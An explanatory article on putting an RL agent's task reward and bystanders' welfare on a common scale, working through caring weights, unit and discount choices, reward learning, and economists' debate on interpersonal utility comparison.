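# Putting an AI agent's task reward and other people's welfare on a common scale

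## What a caring weight is and why its number depends on the units

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make decisions by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects as much reward as it can. The designer chooses the reward to represent a job, for example by giving a positive number for each delivery and a small negative number for each step on the way.

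This kind of task reward accounts only for the person who wanted the job done. If a delivery robot's reward counts only parcels and steps, the robot loses nothing by crossing a gardener's flower bed. One fix is to measure how well things go for the other people whose welfare the robot can change, multiply that number by a weight, and add the result to the task reward. Those people are *bystanders*, the number is the *bystander value*, and the weight is the *caring weight*. At a weight of 0 the robot ignores the gardener, and at a high enough weight it takes a longer route to avoid her flowers. A weight of 0.5 means half as much concern for her as for the job only if both quantities are in the same unit, and the method does not supply one.

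### Returns, values and the considerate reward

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such move. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, and designers often multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Since chance affects what happens, the agent maximizes the expected return, which is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s onwards. For example, if an agent loses 1 point per step and needs 24 steps to finish, its starting state has a value of −24 without discounting. A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave and in which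 rewards stop.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built a weighted sum out of these parts. In their basic set-up one agent learns and acts first, and others use the same environment afterwards. The first agent does not know exactly who will come or what they will want, so it works with a list of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. Its reward for a move to s′ is

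α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′), if s′ is terminal

where r₁ is its task reward and the sum runs over the list. They call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". Doubling both doubles every total and leaves the best policy where it was, so for positive α₁ only the ratio α₂/α₁ affects behaviour. All their experiments set α₁ = 1, which makes α₂ the caring weight. They also give variants. The agent can use the worst value function on the list in place of the average, or count only losses relative to the starting state, or apply a separate coefficient to each bystander. Every variant still multiplies a bystander's number by a coefficient and adds the result to task reward.

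The added term works as intended in simple cases. The conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) tested the agent in a simulated kitchen where it lost 1 point for each action and both coefficients were set to 1. The agent took one extra step to close the fridge so that the next cook's ingredients would not spoil, and two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen after handling peanuts because the next cook had an allergy. With task reward alone, it took neither precaution, and the next cook could not do the job.

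### Three policies and two switching weights

The 2021 preprint contains an experiment small enough to check by hand. Craft World is a grid with a toolshed, a supply of materials and a factory. Two agents each have to fetch wood and a hammer, make a box in the factory and leave. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. The second agent follows a fixed routine: it collects what it can, and if the key is missing it waits at the spot near the exit where the key should reappear. The first agent learns. Because the two act at the same time here, Alamdari and colleagues give it its own reward plus the weight times the second agent's reward at every step, with no discounting. Over a whole episode its score is therefore its own return plus w times the second agent's return, where w is the caring weight. Three policies turned up in training:

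| Caring weight w | What the first agent does | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The switching weights follow from the returns. The three policies score −24 − 123w, −25 − 33w and −33 − 25w. At w = 0 the first score is the highest, but it also falls fastest as w grows. It meets the second where −24 − 123w = −25 − 33w, which gives 90w = 1 and w = 1/90, or about 0.011. The second score meets the third where −25 − 33w = −33 − 25w, so that 8w = 8 and w = 1. (The first and third cross at 9/98, where returning the key already beats both.)

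The lower threshold is so low because the first agent loses only 1 point by returning the key, while the second agent ends up 90 points better off. That gain is large because the second agent receives a penalty of 100 when it cannot finish its box. With a penalty of P instead, the second agent's return without the key would be −23 − P and the threshold would be 1/(P − 10). A penalty of 20 would give a threshold of 1/10. With a penalty of 10 or less, no positive weight would make returning the key better than leaving with it. The upper threshold is exactly 1 because, by design, the first agent loses 8 points by waiting, the second agent avoids losing 8, and a step takes the same number of points from both.

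### One weight in three units

Changing P alters what the second agent cares about, since failure becomes better or worse relative to walking. Changing its unit does not. Suppose someone multiplies all the second agent's rewards by 100, as one does when turning metres into centimetres. Every outcome it ranked above another still ranks above it, and failure is still as bad as 100 steps. Its routine stays the same, and an agent that learned from those rewards would arrive at the same best policy. Dividing by 100 is just as harmless to it. For the first agent, at a constant caring weight of 0.5, the scores become:

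| Second agent's rewards | Leave with the key | Return the key | Let the other go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | −85.5 | **−41.5** | −45.5 |
| multiplied by 100 | −6,174 | −1,675 | **−1,283** |
| divided by 100 | **−24.615** | −25.165 | −33.125 |

So the same weight of 0.5 yields an agent that returns the key, an agent that stands aside and waits, or an agent that walks off with the key and leaves the other stranded. Nobody's preferences changed between the rows. What moved were the switching weights, to 1/9,000 and 1/100 in the second row and to 10/9 and 100 in the third. (Adding a constant to all three of the second agent's returns, by contrast, would have left every choice as it was.)

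The last column of the Craft World table has the same weakness. In the original units, the second and third policies tie for the best sum, at −58. After multiplication by 100, letting the other go first has the best sum, at −2,533 against −3,325. After division by 100, leaving with the key has the best sum, at −25.23 against −25.33 for returning it. Alamdari and colleagues report that in a related experiment, where the two agents act in turn, a very high caring weight lowers the pair's average reward because the first agent puts too much effort into carrying materials for the second. That result makes sense while a point means one step for both agents, but it is of little use once their points mean different things.

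The labels that people attach to weights also depend on the units. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) returns to an example from the earlier papers. Alice loses 20 points if someone walks over her flowers. An agent loses 1 point for each step, and the acting agent loses 50 if it builds a fence. With a weight of 0 on Alice, the agent tramples the flowers. With a weight of 1, which the paper describes as caring about her a little, it walks around them. With a weight of 10, described as caring a lot, it builds the fence, and a third person, Bob, then has to take the long way too. If all Alice's rewards were recorded in numbers ten times as large, so that she lost 200 points when someone trampled her flowers, the agent that cares "a little" would build the fence.

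### Exchange rate times moral weight

The caring weight does two jobs, and it helps to write it as a product:

w = k × m

Here k is the *exchange rate*, the number of task-reward points that correspond to one point of bystander value. The other factor, m, is the *moral weight*, or how much a bystander's welfare should count once both sides are in the same units. Suppose a step in Craft World is equally bad for both agents, so that k = 1 in the original units. A designer who wants the second agent to count half as much as the first sets m = 0.5 and gets w = 0.5. If the second agent's rewards are then multiplied by 100, k drops to 1/100 and w has to drop to 0.005. If they are instead divided by 100, k rises to 100 and w has to rise to 50. With these corrections, the first agent returns the key in all three cases.

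Choosing m is an ethical question, whereas choosing k makes a claim about measurement. Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether any fact could make such a claim true when it compares the welfare of two people.

An observer can estimate w from the agent's behaviour but cannot separate its two factors, k and m. Seeing the agent return the key shows that w lies between 1/90 and 1, and more tasks with other stakes would narrow the range, perhaps to 0.5. But k = 1 with m = 0.5 gives the same behaviour in every state as k = 10 with m = 0.05, or k = 0.1 with m = 5. The first describes an agent that discounts bystanders by half, the second one that barely counts them, and the third one that puts them far above the job. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't describe the agent's ethics until someone has fixed the exchange rate.

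The coefficient is easier to interpret when the second term has a natural unit. One variant in the 2022 paper replaces bystander value with the probability that the next person will be able to carry out some task. Alamdari and colleagues interpret the coefficient in this variant as a budget, the amount of reward the agent is willing to give up so that the other person can act. In their example, an agent has to leave the key to a mail room somewhere, and five people, all equally likely to come next, have access to different rooms. With a coefficient of 1, the agent leaves the key where two of the five can reach it, with 5 where four can, and with 25 in a distant common area open to all. Going from four people to five raises the probability from 0.8 to 1, so the agent will walk up to 5 extra steps for that increase at a coefficient of 25, but only one at a coefficient of 5. This makes the trade-off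 clear in steps, but it doesn't measure how much collecting a package matters to anyone.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) seem to prove the opposite in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They study agents that each maximize their own reward plus a number λ times the average reward of the others in their group, so λ is a caring weight. They show that an observer who sees each agent in two different groups can recover every λ exactly, and everyone's own rewards up to a constant, provided the groups differ enough in how they change the agent's situation. In simulated three-player games, their best method estimated λ with an error of 0.024, where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of data from a single group, the error was 0.352.

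But two assumptions in their model already contain the exchange rate. (This is an inference from the set-up; they do not discuss it in these terms.) The first concerns noise in the agents' choices. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return after taking it and β measures how consistently the agent chooses the better option. The proof assumes that β is known and the same for everyone, so an observer can infer the size of someone's rewards from how consistently she chooses. If her rewards were multiplied by 100, her occasional mistakes would almost disappear. The second assumption is that an agent has the same λ towards every partner, so if it responds more strongly to one partner's rewards than to another's, the difference must come from the units. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the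 matching general result for single agents. A best policy determines the reward only up to changes that preserve what is best, such as multiplying by a positive constant. Noisy choice with a known noise level narrows the reward down further.

Both assumptions are reasonable for simulated agents, whose own rewards in the random games were all either 0 or 1, but they are doubtful for people. Someone who decides quickly would appear to have more at stake than someone who hesitates, and a parent has a different λ for her child than for a stranger.

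### How researchers set the number in practice

The weighted sum remains common in research on cooperation between learning agents. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026) define an agent's utility as α times its own reward plus β times the reward of others, and use the two weights to express its level of altruism. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) measures social welfare with logarithms of payoffs, so it also takes the logarithm of the agent's own payoff to put the two on a similar scale before mixing them.

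Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tune the weights separately for each game and group size. In their game Escape Room, an agent who pulls a lever loses 1 point and lets others out through a door worth 10 points. For five agents, tuning gave a weight on the others' outcomes of 1 in a version that adds true rewards together, and 3 in a version that first rescales each agent's scores to a common spread. They warn that the two weights are not comparable and that the larger one does not mean a stronger preference.

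In another of their experiments, five agents earned points by eating apples, and two of them received 2 points per apple instead of 1. Those two ate about as many apples as the others and finished with about twice the return. They may enjoy apples twice as much, or they may enjoy them equally, with each of their points representing half as much enjoyment. Nothing in the game shows which is true, yet an agent that adds its neighbours' returns to its own will treat an apple for one of these two as worth two apples for anyone else.

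From the start, Alamdari and colleagues listed among their method's limitations the general problem that different agents "may gain rewards at very different scales". They call it a classic philosophical problem and credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with raising it for AI safety. They add that one might try to correct for it through the caring coefficients, but that suitable values may be hard to find. The conference version repeats the passage, and the 2024 paper omits it. This correction would combine k and the moral weight m into a single number, so a designer would need to know k from another source to tell what moral weight she had chosen.

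## Which changes of scale alter what the agent does

Multiplying a bystander's rewards by 100 obviously changes their scale. More often, the scale changes through decisions that don't look like choices of scale, such as how much to penalize each step, how far ahead to look, or whether to average people's rewards or add them up. Mathematicians have worked out which changes to a single reward leave an agent's best policy the same. Several of those changes can alter the best policy when the agent maximizes the sum of two rewards.

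### An agent with one reward

A *positive affine transformation* multiplies a quantity by a positive number c and adds a constant b. Applying one to an agent's expected returns cannot change which policy is best, because multiplying every policy's expected return by the same c and adding the same b keeps the policies in the same order.

Designers set rewards rather than returns, however, and a constant added to the reward counts once per step. If every reward r becomes cr + b, an undiscounted return G over T steps becomes cG + bT. When all episodes have the same length, bT is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect how policies rank. The same is true in a discounted task that never ends, where the constant adds b/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. But if the agent's choices affect T, a positive b rewards longer episodes and a negative b penalizes them.

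One other kind of safe change is a form of *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards in training to guide an agent towards its goal. Reward shaping can also go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which four positions lead to a goal worth 100 points, and each move before the goal loses the agent 1 point. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent can gain points forever by going forward and back. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle did something similar. It was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, and it went round in circles near its starting point.

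*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which Klassen presents, provides the remedy. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the reward for moving from s to s′ increases by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Moving back then loses whatever moving forward gained. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state (with the potential set to 0 where the episode ends). That amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other added term can make a wrong policy look best in some environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, this converse relies on a technical assumption about the environment's transitions.

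In one fixed environment, more changes keep the same actions best in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of them.

These results concern best policies, but some training methods deliberately keep the agent's choices a little random. In the method from *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020), each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(Q/η), where Q is the action's expected return and η is called the temperature. If two actions are equally likely and one has an expected return 1 point higher, an update at a temperature of 1 raises the better action's probability to 73%. If all rewards were 100 times larger and the temperature stayed the same, that probability would rise to practically 100%. The method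 avoids this by recomputing the temperature from the data. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO, a widely used training method for language models, is sensitive to positive affine transformations of its rewards.

### Two rewards in a sum

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) mentions positive scaling as the trivial example of two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. In a weighted sum it is no longer trivial. Suppose someone multiplies the task reward by c₁ and the bystander's rewards by c₂. With G₁ and G₂ for the two returns and w for the caring weight, the agent now maximizes

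c₁G₁ + w·c₂G₂ = c₁ · (G₁ + w·(c₂/c₁)·G₂)

The factor c₁ in front doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, so the agent acts as if it had the original rewards and a caring weight of w·c₂/c₁. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, this weight is still w and the behaviour stays the same. Otherwise, the best policy changes in any task whose switching weight lies between w and w·c₂/c₁.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step. It can cross a flower bed in 6 steps, which makes the gardener lose 10 points, or go around in 10 steps, with no loss to her. If the robot gives her welfare a weight of w, the two routes score −6 − 10w and −10, so it goes around when w is above 0.4. If w is 1, doubling the task reward lowers the effective weight to 0.5, and the robot still goes around. Tripling the reward lowers the effective weight to 0.33, and the robot crosses the flower bed.

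This problem already arises in robotics, even when the objectives don't involve other people. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe a vacuuming robot whose designer wants it to clean, save energy and spare its motors, with rewards that might be measured in square feet, kilowatt-hours and newtons. They observe that knowing the desired trade-off does not narrow down the reasonable weights unless the designer also knows the scale of each reward. In practice, people find the weights by trial and error.

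### Constants when the agent can finish early or late

If the designer adds half a point to the reward for each step, the robot loses 0.5 points per step instead of 1. It then loses 3 points on the direct route and 5 on the detour, a difference of 2, and the switching weight falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the robot loses 2 points per step instead, the switching weight rises to 0.8. In both cases the designer has only added a constant to each step's reward, but this rescales the whole task reward because it consists entirely of step penalties.

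Adding a larger constant has a worse effect. With 2 points added, every step earns 1 point, so the route through the flowers is worth 6 and the longer route around them is worth 10. The robot goes around even at a caring weight of 0, because it earns points for walking, though an onlooker might think it cares about the gardener. It would earn even more by never arriving.

Adding a constant to the bystander value can also change what the agent does. In the basic method of Alamdari and colleagues, the agent receives the weighted bystander value when it finishes. If that value is negative, the agent can put off the loss by not finishing. They prove that the best policy still finishes with probability 1 if there is no discounting, every move gives the agent a negative task reward, and some policy is certain to finish from every state. Under these conditions, a policy that might never finish has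 an expected return of minus infinity from some state, while a policy that is certain to finish has a finite expected return.

With discounting, the guarantee fails. Suppose γ is 0.9, each step has a reward of −1, and the next person's value is −50 whatever the agent does. At a caring weight of 1, the agent scores −1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −46 if it finishes on its next move. If it never finishes, it scores −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10, so it never finishes. Below a weight of 0.2, it would finish at once. Raising the weight from below 0.2 to 1 therefore stops the agent from finishing its task and helps no one, since the next person's value is the same either way.

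Adding 50 to all of the next person's values fixes this without changing her preferences, because finishing then scores −1. Adding a constant to the bystander value therefore doesn't affect which way of finishing the agent chooses in an undiscounted task, but it can determine whether the agent finishes at all. The variant that ignores improvements over the starting state has the same problem. It uses the lower of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so if both are −50, the agent still receives −50. Subtracting V(s₀) would give the agent 0 for leaving the next person no worse off.

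### Shaping as a constant that varies from state to state

Potential-based shaping doesn't change a bystander's own best policy, but it does change the values that a caring agent uses. Skalse and colleagues prove that it turns every value V(s) into V(s) − Φ(s). Suppose the gardener's value is −10 when she finds her flowers trampled and 0 when she finds them intact. Someone training a model of her behaviour might shape her reward with potentials of −10 and 0 for those states. Klassen remarks that a potential equal to the value function makes learning easy, because the shaped value function is then 0 everywhere. But since both states now have a value of 0, the robot crosses the flowers however high its caring weight is.

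The same shaping does not change the robot's behavior if the robot adds up the gardener's rewards step by step from a common start, using the same discount factor it applies to its own rewards. Multiplying a shaping term by the caring weight w gives another shaping term, with potential wΦ, which cancels over the episode like any other.

### How far ahead a value looks

A reward of 1 on every step, forever, is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If the bystander value comes from a model that uses 0.99 and the task reward uses 0.9, a steady benefit to the bystander counts ten times as much as an equal steady benefit to the task. Comparing the two reward functions would not reveal this difference, because it comes from the discount factors.

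Dividing the caring weight by 10 does not correct the distortion, because its size depends on when things happen. A loss of 10 points that occurs immediately is worth 10 at either discount factor. If it occurs 20 steps later, it is worth about 1.2 at a factor of 0.9 and 8.2 at 0.99, a ratio of 6.7. The ratio starts at 1 and grows past 10 as the delay increases, so no single correction of the weight can work. Task reward and other people's welfare need the same discount factor before any exchange rate between them can hold.

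The length of a step matters in a similar way. If a program records the gardener's enjoyment every second instead of every minute, an undiscounted total has sixty times as many entries and is sixty times as large, unless each entry is divided by sixty.

Some methods add a value function to the reward at every step, not only at the end. Krakovna and colleagues, whose work Alamdari and colleagues review, do this with the value of future tasks and multiply it by 1 − γ until the agent finishes. They interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the current task ends at this step and a future one begins. The factor also puts the value on the same per-step scale as the reward. A steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns either value back into 1.

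### Averaging over people or adding them up

The basic formula of Alamdari and colleagues averages over a list of value functions, with probabilities that sum to 1. Their version with a separate coefficient for each bystander adds the bystanders together. With one bystander the two agree. Now let the gardener have 99 neighbours who don't mind where the robot walks:

| How the agent combines 100 bystanders | Loss from crossing the flowers | Switching weight |
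|---|---|---|
| sum | 10 | 0.4 |
| average | 0.1 | 40 |

At a weight of 1, which protected the gardener when she was alone, the averaging robot tramples her flowers. Her loss is the same as before, but the average now includes more people who are indifferent to it. If the robot sums instead, a nuisance that takes 0.1 points from each of the 100 people adds up to 10, as much as the gardener's ruined flower bed, and in a town of 10,000 it adds up to 1,000. A weight that a designer tuned in a small test can therefore make the agent reckless in a crowd if it averages, or unable to do its job if it sums.

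Averaging also removes the distinction between how likely a harm is and how many people it affects. Alamdari and colleagues let the list stand for several people, for one person whose wishes are unknown, or for anything in between. An expected loss of 0.1 might mean that one person in a hundred is certain to lose 10 points, or that a single passer-by has a 1% chance of losing 10 points. The agent treats the two cases alike. Whether it should is a moral question, and choosing to average settles it before anyone picks a weight.

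### Values learned from choices

So far we have taken the gardener's rewards as given. In practice a system would have to infer them from what she does or says she prefers, which is called *reward learning*. Skalse and colleagues ask which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same, and which would leave the result the same in the intended use. The data suffice if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

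Error-free choices don't reveal the unit of an agent's reward, because multiplying the reward by any positive number predicts the same choices. Choices between gambles also reveal how large one difference in return is relative to another. But they fix returns only up to a positive affine transformation, which leaves the unit and the zero undetermined. Von Neumann and Morgenstern established this for utility in general, and Skalse and colleagues confirm it for sequential tasks.

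Mistakes help, as they did in the model of Villin and Dimitrakakis, which is a form of *Boltzmann rationality*. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same idea to comparisons and gives the probability that a person chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (u(A) − u(B))))

where u is her utility and β is again her consistency. Given β and unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour, Skalse and colleagues show that the data determine the reward of every possible transition, size included. They warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

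Inferring utilities from choices also requires knowing β, since the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in utility. Suppose the gardener compares intact flowers with trampled ones many times. In the morning she chooses the intact ones 95% of the time. In the evening she minds the damage just as much, but she is tired, clicks carelessly and chooses them only 60% of the time. A program that assumes β = 1 infers a loss of 2.94 points from the morning data and 0.41 from the evening data. If a detour reduces the robot's reward by 4 points, the robot would go around the flowers at a weight above 1.4 using the morning estimate, but only above 9.9 using the evening one.

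The scale of the gardener's welfare would not matter to an agent that serves only her. Skalse and colleagues conclude that in a fixed environment many kinds of data are good enough for computing a best policy, partly because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are best. But when her welfare is one term in a weighted sum, rescaling that term alone can change the best policy. A robot can therefore have enough data to act for the gardener but not enough to weigh her welfare against a job.

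Even if β is known, a program that watches only her actions learns the average reward of each action, but not how that average splits between outcomes. Suppose she plants seeds that sprout half the time. Success might be worth 10 and failure −10, or both might be worth 0. The average is 0 either way, so she would appear equally keen to plant. If a robot then crushes the seedlings, failure becomes certain, and she loses 10 points under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transitions in a new environment differ from those in the old one, a reward learned this way can take essentially any value. Asking her to compare the outcomes directly would avoid this particular gap.

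Learning both sides of the trade-off from one person's answers adds another ambiguity. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert answer that one option is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better on a different objective. In their model, the tendency to answer "better" depends on the sum of the differences on all objectives, and the tendency to answer "incomparable" depends on how far apart those differences are, multiplied by a sensitivity that the program also has to learn. They note that with several objectives, adding a constant is no longer the only undetectable change, as it is with a single objective.

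A calculation from their formula shows that this can completely hide a bystander's loss. Suppose an option is better for the job by 3 points and worse for a bystander by 1. The two differences sum to 2, and the gap between them is 4. Halving the gap and doubling the sensitivity leaves every answer exactly as likely as before, but with the sum unchanged, the differences are now 2 for the job and 0 for the bystander.

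One response is to choose a unit by convention. *MORAL* (2022) describes a method that learns a reward from each of several experts and divides it by the size of that expert's expected return, so that every expert's return has size 1. Without this step, a reward with large numbers could make a single answer rule out most of the candidate weights. But adding a constant to a reward still changes its scale after the division. If an expert's return is −10 over ten steps, adding 0.9 per step brings it to −1, so dividing by its size leaves the differences between outcomes ten times larger than they would have been without the constant.

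### Experiments that rescale one objective

For a plain weighted sum, every sweep over caring weights, such as the one in Craft World, doubles as a rescaling experiment.

In the 2021 workshop paper *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas rescaled rewards directly. Their rules apply a nonlinear function to each reward before adding, so that losses count for more than gains. They did not test a plain sum. They used four small grid worlds, each with a performance reward for doing the task and an alignment reward that penalizes side effects. In Breakable Bottles, the agent can drop and break the bottles it carries. In Sokoban, it has to move a box, and the quick route pushes the box permanently into a corner. In Doors, it can save moves by leaving doors open. They ran each world in its original form and then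 with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100.

The table has results for three of the five rules. ELA uses the curve 1 − exp(−x). SFELLA uses the same curve for losses and ln(x + 1) for gains. The threshold rule, from earlier work, first raises the alignment reward to a set level and then maximizes performance. Higher scores are better, and one alignment point is worth 10 to 50 performance points in the score, depending on the world.

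| World | Change | ELA | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | alignment × 0.1 | −14.93 | −14.36 | −15.24 |
| Sokoban | none | 10.55 | 11.06 | 10.91 |
| Sokoban | alignment × 10 | 10.65 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| Breakable Bottles | none | 4.61 | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Breakable Bottles | performance × 100 | −16.27 | 5.38 | 2.04 |
| Doors | none | 3.20 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Doors | performance × 100 | −27.93 | 4.94 | 4.01 |

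In Sokoban, shrinking the penalties to a tenth of their original size lowered all three scores by about 25 points. Even the threshold rule failed, presumably because its threshold was not rescaled and the smaller penalties no longer fell below it.

SFELLA held up much better than ELA when performance rewards grew, probably because of the shapes of their curves. ELA turns gains of 1 and 2 points into 0.63 and 0.86. If those gains are multiplied by 10, the results differ by less than 0.0001, so the agent can hardly tell a good result from a better one. SFELLA uses a logarithm for gains, so multiplying all large gains by 10 adds nearly the same amount to each and barely changes the gaps between them. This does not hold for losses, and SFELLA was less steady when the alignment reward changed. With penalties 100 times larger, its score fell from 11.06 to 2.97 in Sokoban and from 27.44 to 16.39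 in a version of the bottle world where the agent can pick dropped bottles up again.

These scores are averages over 5,000 episodes of learning, so they include mistakes that an agent later stopped making. Smith and colleagues report that after learning, the best of their rules and the threshold rule differed very little. They give only one score per condition and no measure of chance variation, so small differences between scores are unreliable.

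One difference in their results is too large to dismiss on those grounds. For a weighted sum, multiplying alignment by 10 is equivalent to multiplying performance by 0.1, because the two differ only by a common factor of 10. In Sokoban, all five rules scored between 10 and 12 with alignment multiplied by 10. With performance multiplied by 0.1, SFELLA and the threshold rule did about as well as before, but the other three scored around −15. This can happen because a curve such as 1 − exp(−x) does not scale in proportion to x. If a designer applies such a curve to the rewards before adding them, multiplying both rewards by the same factor can change what the agent does, which would not happen with a plain weighted sum.

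## Whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's

Setting an exchange rate between a robot's points and a gardener's welfare is a new version of the old problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's. Economists call the old problem the interpersonal comparison of *utility*, where utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for someone or how strongly she prefers it. Hardly anyone finds such comparisons mysterious in everyday life. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which of his friends would enjoy it most. It is harder to say what would make one answer correct.

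### Robbins's missing test

In the early 1930s, most English economists thought that economics itself supported moving money from the rich to the poor. They argued that people value an extra pound less the more income they have, so a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Transferring it therefore raises total utility, as long as production doesn't fall. Lionel Robbins (1932) accepted that each person values extra goods less the more she has, which compares different uses of one person's money. He rejected the inference from this to a comparison between two people.

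Robbins objected that nobody could test such a comparison. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what he chooses. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. Examining their blood would only be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilization who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one. Robbins thought nobody could show that the visitor was wrong.

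Robbins wrote that governments may still treat citizens as equally capable of satisfaction, because it is convenient or because they think it right, but cannot claim that science has established it. In his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist very slender. If he was right, choosing the exchange rate k between two people is partly a moral choice, like choosing the moral weight m.

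### What choices between gambles measure

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive numerical utilities, and not only a ranking, from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose the gardener's intact flower bed has a utility of 1 and the trampled bed has a utility of 0. She can choose either a half-trampled bed for certain or a gamble between the intact bed and the trampled one. If she is indifferent when the chance of the intact bed is 70%, the half-trampled bed has a utility of 0.7. The method requires her to rank all gambles consistently. It also requires that no outcome be so good or bad that no probability can offset it, and that mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same probability, never reverse her preference between them.

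Her answers show that going from trampled to half-trampled matters more to her than going from half-trampled to intact, by a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, but her unit and zero remain arbitrary. A cyclist whose path the robot might block can answer the same kind of questions and get his own scale from 0 to 1, but the two sets of answers don't relate his 1 to hers. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (Christian List, 2002) quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that if the difference were the same in all directions, no one could ever discover it.

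Leaving out comparison is not much of an option either. In his impossibility theorem, Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's utilities into one overall ranking. He required a rule to work for every possible set of utilities, follow unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two. If the ranking also has to stay the same when each person's scale changes separately, the only rules left always follow the same person's preferences. Amartya Sen showed that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities don't avoid this result, because each person's unit and zero can still be set separately.

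List shows that acceptable rules become possible once some comparison between people is meaningful. The comparison can be of *levels* (she is worse off with trampled flowers than he is with a blocked path), of *units* (she loses twice as much as he does), or of each person's position relative to a *zero line* that means the same for everyone. A zero line alone is enough for some rules, including ones that multiply people's gains.

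### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

By the 1950s, economists had largely given up on defining social welfare as a sum of utilities. Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* revived this definition with a theorem. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem in terms of what is better for each person and what is better overall. The first two premises are that the overall ranking of gambles and each person's ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The third is a Pareto principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

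These premises imply that the overall ranking ranks gambles by a weighted sum of individual expected utilities. By the Pareto principle, two gambles that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good overall, so overall value is a function of individual expected utilities alone. Mixing two gambles half and half averages each person's expected utility, and by the first premise it also averages overall value. The function's value at the midpoint between any two points must therefore be the average of its values at those points. This makes it a weighted sum plus a constant, and the Pareto principle allows positive weights.

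Critics have attacked the premises. Suppose a robot has to cross one of two gardeners' flower beds, and crossing either would be equally bad overall. The first premise implies that tossing a coin is just as good as always crossing the same gardener's bed. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer has to reject that premise, as Peter Diamond did in 1967.

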